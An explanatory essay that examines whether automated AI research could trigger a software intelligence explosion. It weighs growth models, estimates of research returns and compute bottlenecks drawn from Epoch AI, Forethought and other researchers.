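*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes, without endorsing it, an even bleaker possibility called the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. Using base 2, an AI that starts with 1,000 units gains about 10. If it then puts in all 1,010 units, it gains only about a hundredth of a unit more than it did the first time. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

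Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is human evolution. If each step up in intelligence took exponentially more work, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Yudkowsky admits that this is very oversimplified. Evolution also isn't much like a research laboratory, so the comparison is only weak evidence about AI research.

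When Chollet repeated the claim about linear progress in a later essay, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent times, but blames the way human institutions do research. Chollet also argued that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, because something always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks.

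GDP is a good counterexample to a claim about all systems. It is weaker evidence about an AI running on a fixed stock of chips, because the world economy grew with the help of more and more people, machines and energy.

Chollet and Yudkowsky are also measuring different things. Progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, and it is hard to say which scale suits "understanding of physics". A similar problem affects Thorstad's evidence that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. These ratings are logarithmic by design, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. This point about ratings doesn't address weather forecasting, another of Thorstad's examples. For a software intelligence explosion, the most useful measure is how much research an AI can do on the same chips.

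### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the race between effort and difficulty. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it is:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **A** is software quality, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment.
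- **E** is the research labour at work at that moment, measured in expert researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1, and about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7.
- **β** (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With a β of 1, the growth rate halves.

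The growth rate is the speed of progress relative to the current level of A, so dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

More labour raises the top of the fraction, and harder problems raise the bottom.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual limits on the two exponents. β is above 0 because people find the easiest ideas first. λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. Adding an identical second factory doubles output, but adding a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first contributes almost nothing.

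In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and he guesses that they might progress 50 times as fast. If we count a thousandfold increase in thinking speed as a thousandfold increase in labour, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. The speed-up is only a guess, but the example shows that a λ well below 1 is compatible with very large speed-ups.

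If E is a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 9 months and the third 18. Constant effort therefore produces linear progress in software quality. If effort grows exponentially, software quality eventually grows exponentially too, so no fixed β can produce the result that Chollet describes. That would require research to get harder much faster than this equation allows.

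### When software supplies the labour

With full automation, each advance can add to the research effort, because the researchers are AI systems that run on the chips and use the software they are improving. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run about 20 million of these AI researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 estimate by a research group that studies AI trends. It starts with about 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure based partly on OpenAI's chips and partly on ChatGPT's traffic. The difficult part is deciding how many tokens equal one person's working day, and Epoch AI tries two approaches:

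1. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives roughly 80 million workers.
2. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. For an eight-hour day, that makes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combines these into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Another method, which compares the chips' computation with a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. But the leading AI companies together have roughly 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers, so even 100,000 would be a large increase.

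These are estimates of how many workers the chips could run if the software were good enough. They don't mean that GPT-5 could have replaced 7 million people, since there was a lot of work it couldn't do.

If each automated researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour, E, is therefore proportional to the software's efficiency, A. This gives E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips and stays constant when hardware is fixed.

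If efficiency gains continue at their present pace, Chan and colleagues expect that this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

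Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. By the same measure, the Moore's law figures imply an r of about 5 for chip density. But Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measure research by total spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Counting labour alone would give a lower r.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. Ord's r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Their values can still be quite different. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then λ/β is 2, but Ord's r is only 1.25. The two are equal when β is 1, which makes them easy to confuse.

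The step from A to E is simplest for gains that let the same chips run more copies. For gains that make each AI more capable, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers, E, still grows in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". This assumption strongly affects whether progress accelerates. If E grows as A raised to some power m, the growth rate rises when mλ is larger than β, which means that r has to exceed 1/m. An r of 0.7 is enough for acceleration if m is 1.5, but r has to be above 2 if m is 0.5.

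The value of m could be above 1, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But m would be below 1 if people still had to do part of the work, because the number of people doesn't rise when the software improves.

Ord points out that this kind of equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more research of a given quality. An AI that could also make itself smarter would have another way to progress, so Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound.

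### Three worked examples

Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes r about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software is reducing the computing power needed for training. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes around two weeks. For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

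The λ of 1.40 in this example is suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the speedup at two or below. This may be because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of its effects were attributed to them.

We can cap λ at 1 and keep the same r by lowering β to 0.72. Progress still accelerates, since that depends on r, but it now takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which has shrunk from 0.39 to 0.28. So software quality has to improve nearly 4,000-fold before progress is ten times as fast, compared with about 370-fold in the original example.

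In a less favourable case, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | When is progress ten times as fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | After about 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months | After about 23 months |
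| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | 107 months | Never |

The values of r in the table are close together given how uncertain the estimates are, but nine doublings of software quality, a 512-fold increase, take less than a year and a half in the first row and almost nine years in the last. Even in the last row, software quality grows faster than linearly, though after nine doublings its growth rate has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was at the start.

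### How long can acceleration last?

For progress to become ten times as fast in these examples, r has to stay above 1 for 8.5 to 12 doublings. This assumption is demanding but not absurd, because AI researchers have achieved about 9.5 doublings since GPT-2, which is similar to the 8.5 needed for the shortest acceleration.

This acceleration can't continue forever. If the values in the first row of the table always held, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of computing can do, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The prediction of infinite quality also comes partly from economists' choice of equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt were A multiplied by its own logarithm, growth would be faster than exponential, but A would remain finite at every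 date.

Thorstad gives population growth as a cautionary example. A famous 1960 model fitted past growth well with an accelerating curve, which predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, an r above 1 in the past doesn't guarantee that r will stay above 1 for the next ten doublings. But Ord argues that such a model can be useful even if it fits only for a short time, because capabilities may rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

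Progress could still be very fast for a short time even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* distinguishes an initial jump in the pace of progress from any later acceleration. The pace would jump because companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether it would then accelerate further depends on diminishing returns. The 17-month calculation includes only the later acceleration, because it starts from today's pace.

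The jump could be large. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by 100, then in the unfavourable case where λ is 0.7 and β is 1, progress would immediately become about 25 times as fast (100^0.7). The first doubling of software quality would take less than six days instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 23% longer than the one before, but the first four would still take only about a month in total, compared with 18 months at today's pace. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be slower than it is now, but software quality would already have doubled 15 times, if that much improvement is possible.

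That month would count as an intelligence explosion under the looser definition, since it contains a year and a half of progress, but it wouldn't meet the stricter definitions because growth slows from the first day.

The size of the burst in progress depends heavily on how much effective research labour increases. A hundred times as many researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so effective labour might increase by much less than a hundredfold. If it increased only tenfold, progress would start at about five times today's pace and then slow down.

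## What do the measurements say about software progress?

Whether progress keeps speeding up after automation depends largely on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody can measure r for a fully automated research workforce, because no company has one yet. But the decades people have spent improving AI software give some idea of how quickly the work gets harder.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if software has improved at a steady pace, because research effort must then have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. For example, if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months while the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5.

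The arithmetic is easy, but both growth rates are hard to measure. The method also assumes that research by AI systems will advance the field the way research by people did.

### Estimates from several fields

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brings together estimates by Epoch AI for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
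| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the one for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant to leading AI systems, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

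Forethought also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. This estimate is very shaky, because close to half of the families hardly improved, so the median could easily have been near zero, and because most programmers don't work on improving basic algorithms.

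Forethought's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the figures in the table because those figures leave out some kinds of progress. Techniques that developers apply after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities can matter more than doing old tasks more efficiently. Forethought thinks each of these might double r. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power. These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they change the estimate as much as the choice of field does.

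Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research labour, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89 (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21), and the estimate for computer vision is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09).

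The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, which looks like good evidence for an explosion if papers are a reasonable measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that they are. Many language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that made these models possible. It also misses much of the work people do at AI companies, such as training models.

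Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from counting papers.

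That method has the opposite problem, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. It is hard to know by how much, because nobody has good figures for academic computing power.

The data on results are also poor. For most fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement over many years and had to assume that it was constant. Chess is an exception, since ratings track the progress of chess programs over time. Chess has the best data and also the lowest r, which is a little worrying, although chess programs are not much like language models.

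Even a perfect estimate might not apply once AI automates research. Economists designed the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has seen how any field responds to such an increase.

### How fast is software improving?

Estimating r requires a figure for growth in algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of that growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, the highest from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates differ partly because the 3-fold figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, while the other two cover the whole process of developing a model. Estimates of the compute behind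 models released since 2024 are also uncertain.

Growth in research effort is uncertain too. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and not all of them are researchers. The table shows what r would be with different combinations of these figures:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
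| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The lowest of these values is right at 1, the threshold for acceleration, and all of them come from a period when hardware was growing rapidly. If the tenfold estimate is right, r could fall by half and still be high enough for acceleration, but if the threefold estimate is right, even a slightly lower r may be too low.

### Two conditions instead of one

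A single value of r treats all research labour as interchangeable. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and in the standard equation some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and replaces the single measure with two:

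- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. If an AI that already writes code starts to write better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency.

A software explosion needs both measures to improve quickly. If AI becomes enormously efficient but can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the other half, and their work soon limits the pace of research. With the central values in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour would then allow only about six times as much research as people could do alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

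If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the available chips supply only as much labour as the human staff, total research can at most double. Learning to do more tasks doesn't add AI workers, so the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

In symbols, the two conditions are:

efficiency: r_E = λη / β > 1

capability: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ measures how much extra simultaneous effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. The other symbols are new:

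- **η** (eta) is the percentage by which AI's research output per unit of compute rises when the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%.
- **μ** (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when technology rises by 1%.
- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1, so neglected tasks limit the whole project.

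For progress to accelerate in the long run, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The smaller of these two returns determines whether that happens.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, by comparing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training, one of which puts progress at only 9% a year because it excludes gains that depend on the scale of training. If efficiency had grown 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the estimate would be below 1.

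The capability return is harder to measure, since there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli gets around this using time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute.
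2. Long tasks account for only part of all working time, and the amount falls steadily as tasks get longer. On Tadepalli's estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.
3. Comparing this with the growth in research staff, and allowing for how well tasks substitute for one another, gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

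So capability seems to have a wide margin, but the evidence for the second and third steps is thin. Tadepalli uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours to estimate how working time falls off, and the longest took people 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. If σ were zero, so that no task could make up for another, the capability return would drop to about 1.35. A less favourable but still plausible spread of task lengths would then lower it to about 0.5.

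To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and warns that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, so the 49% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of an explosion. We'd expect a result near half because the central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1.

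Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but occurred 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency growth would help answer the question more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

The model is also incomplete in ways that make an explosion look easier. It includes only inference compute, so automated researchers never wait for chips to test an idea, and nobody spends three months training the next model. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. On the other hand, the model does not separately represent AI that chooses research directions better than any human, and people always keep some of the tasks, so full automation would need a different model.

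### How much does a better AI speed up research?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and whether the extra research is enough to produce the next improvement. The index combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues find that software progress can sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on a model's score raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, if better algorithms help as much as more training compute does. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling effort doubles efficiency. Progress therefore sustains its acceleration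 only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% a point.

The productivity gain seems to have been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

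Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's staff very likely did. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Research needs compute as well as labour, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast won't get four times as much research done.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure could be much higher. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by only 2%, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 17% to reach the same fourfold total. That would be above the threshold. These numbers are only an illustration, but there are reasons to think the gain per point is increasing. An AI that can finish a few lines of code saves a little typing, while one that can run an experiment overnight saves a day's work.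 Cunningham and colleagues judge that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite a comparison of research decisions by Anthropic's models and its human researchers, in which the models of 2025 made the better choice half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The threshold could be wrong as well. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, each doubling of research effort produces about twice as much progress, and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold because companies are using far more AI in research, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in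 six months.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the calibration that AI's contribution is below the level needed for an explosion but probably approaching it. The central estimates seem to support this, but the uncertainty in efficiency growth alone means the threshold could be above or below the present figure.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish more about how much work their AI does than about how much faster their research is going. Anthropic, which gives the most detailed figures, divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It calculated that AI completes 26% of the work with only high-level supervision. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. But its GPT-6 model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers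 can complete in hours or days.

The share of work that AI does is easy to mistake for how much it speeds up the work. If AI takes over 26% of the staff's work and they spend the time saved on the other 74%, they get about 1.35 times as much done in total. That is useful, but far less than a tenfold acceleration. The share might also be high because AI does many small jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

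How fast the share changes is more informative, because it bears on Tadepalli's capability condition. The part of the work that AI did not complete on its own fell from 99% to 74% between March and August 2026, a pace that would halve it in a year. With Tadepalli's central values, software progress alone needs to cut the human-only part by about 28% a year. If software accounts for 46% of the change at Anthropic, it is cutting the human-only part by about 27% a year, almost exactly the required pace. This is a very rough check from two data points, and some of the change may have come from staff getting used to delegating. Still, it suggests that the capability condition may be closer to its threshold than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

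Output figures can mislead too. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is only one part of research, so more of it doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. A company's progress might also speed up because it bought more chips, even if its AI contributes very little.

An experiment by METR shows how AI could do a lot of research without causing much acceleration. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much less. If other research is like this, a company could hand over most of its routine optimisation to AI and then find that running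 more agents achieves little. However, the result comes from a single task, and later models may be able to keep making progress for longer.

Outsiders would need to know two things to estimate acceleration directly. They would need to know how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how the companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that last kind of spending.

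## Would software progress stall without more computing power for experiments?

AI researchers have had more computing power for their experiments almost every year, and estimates of r from past progress include the benefit of that growth. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow enormously while the chips for testing ideas stayed the same. If extra labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments, progress could stall even if r is above 1.

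Researchers run experiments because theory and hunches don't reliably predict what a change will do. They often have to test a change on models of several sizes, since one that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Roughly 90% of that went on experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models, rather than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also puts the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The OpenAI figures are rough because they rely on documents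 that investors saw before the year ended. Spending also overstates how much computation the experiments involve, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run.

At about $2 an hour for an H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, the remaining $4.5 billion or so would buy 2.25 billion chip-hours. That would give each of 2,000 human researchers more than a million chip-hours a year, but each of the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run would get about 110, or less than five days on one chip. OpenAI has much more compute now, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts its planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. But even ten times the 2024 budget for experiments would give each automated researcher less than seven weeks a year on one chip.

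### How a scarce input limits research

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

R = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- **R** is research output.
- **L** is research labour, from people and AI systems together. (The growth equation earlier used E for this.)
- **E** is the compute available for experiments.
- **a** is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
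- **ρ** (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. It gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), here between labour and experiment compute.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and research output approaches a ceiling of (1−a)^(1/ρ)·E. With a = 0.5 and E = 1, this ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and unlimited labour can at most double research output. If σ is 0.83, ρ is −0.2, and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times the starting level.

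The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level, with experiment compute fixed:

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) takes a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15 from studies of other parts of the economy. That range would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

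Research can't stay at its top speed either. Near the ceiling, more labour achieves almost nothing, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls. A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration on fixed hardware, however high r is, though it still allows a burst. If research output rose 32-fold and λ were 0.7, software progress would briefly be about 11 times as fast. With a σ of 0.5, it would be only 1.6 times as fast, which is too little to count as an explosion.

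### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, research compute and the price of compute, which gave them fewer than 30 data points.

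The method relies on chips having become much cheaper per calculation while researchers haven't. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should now use a lot more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should keep the ratio about the same and spend a growing share of its budget on staff. σ measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

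The simplest version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If that is right, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and an explosion would depend only on whether r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried counting experiments instead of compute. They assumed that useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. They calculated the number of experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute for its largest models, then multiplying by a factor for extrapolating from smaller tests. That factor is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth of the full size.

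Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Companies nevertheless shifted their budgets towards compute, as we'd expect if they needed the experiments and couldn't replace them with labour. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

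In this version, better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments. Suppose a company has 300 units of research compute, its largest training run takes 100 units, and a useful experiment has to be 1% of that size, so it can run 300 experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, its research compute is worth 600 of the old units, but its largest training run is worth 200, so a useful experiment takes 2 and the company can still run only 300. A software explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

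There is some reason to prefer the second version. Accounting for the size of the largest models changed the estimate drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data are much too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. Once the calculation holds training compute constant, research compute can't vary either, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers responded to prices.

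The ratio of a third also looks wrong. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, σ could change a lot.

The estimates stay similar when Whitfill and Wu use only DeepMind's data, or leave out 2024 because AI might already have been helping with research. However, calculating the price of compute another way lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so output would have a ceiling. The ceiling would be high, at roughly 300 times the starting output if labour and compute have equal weight.

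### How much would researchers slow down with less compute?

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a · E^(1−a). Research output has no ceiling, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^a. Progress then accelerates on fixed hardware only if a × r is above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill set a at about a third, because compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of research spending. So r would have to be above 3, and all their central estimates are below 2. Compute's share of spending is a good measure of its contribution only if companies face competitive prices and divide their budgets well between compute and other inputs. A company that bought chips early to prepare for automated research would make compute look more important than it is.

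The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more favourable estimate, based on guesswork and some polling. Greenblatt thinks AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this implies a weight of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour. An r above 1.67 would then be enough. Of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, only the one for language models, 1.89, is that high.

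Greenblatt's figure assumes that σ is 1, but a σ of 0.5 with a labour weight of 0.83 would also make research 2.5 times slower when compute falls to a tenth. In that case, even unlimited labour could increase research output only sixfold. To tell these possibilities apart, we'd need to know what happens to research output when labour becomes abundant, which is harder for researchers to imagine than a smaller compute budget.

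### Ways round the bottleneck

Forethought accepts that compute may eventually limit a software explosion but expects the limit to come late. Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research, because they often come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever is abundant. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

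The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That exceeds the ceiling for a σ of 0.7 in the table, although eight guesses are weak evidence. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference at first. A hundredfold increase in labour raises research output 6 to 10 times.

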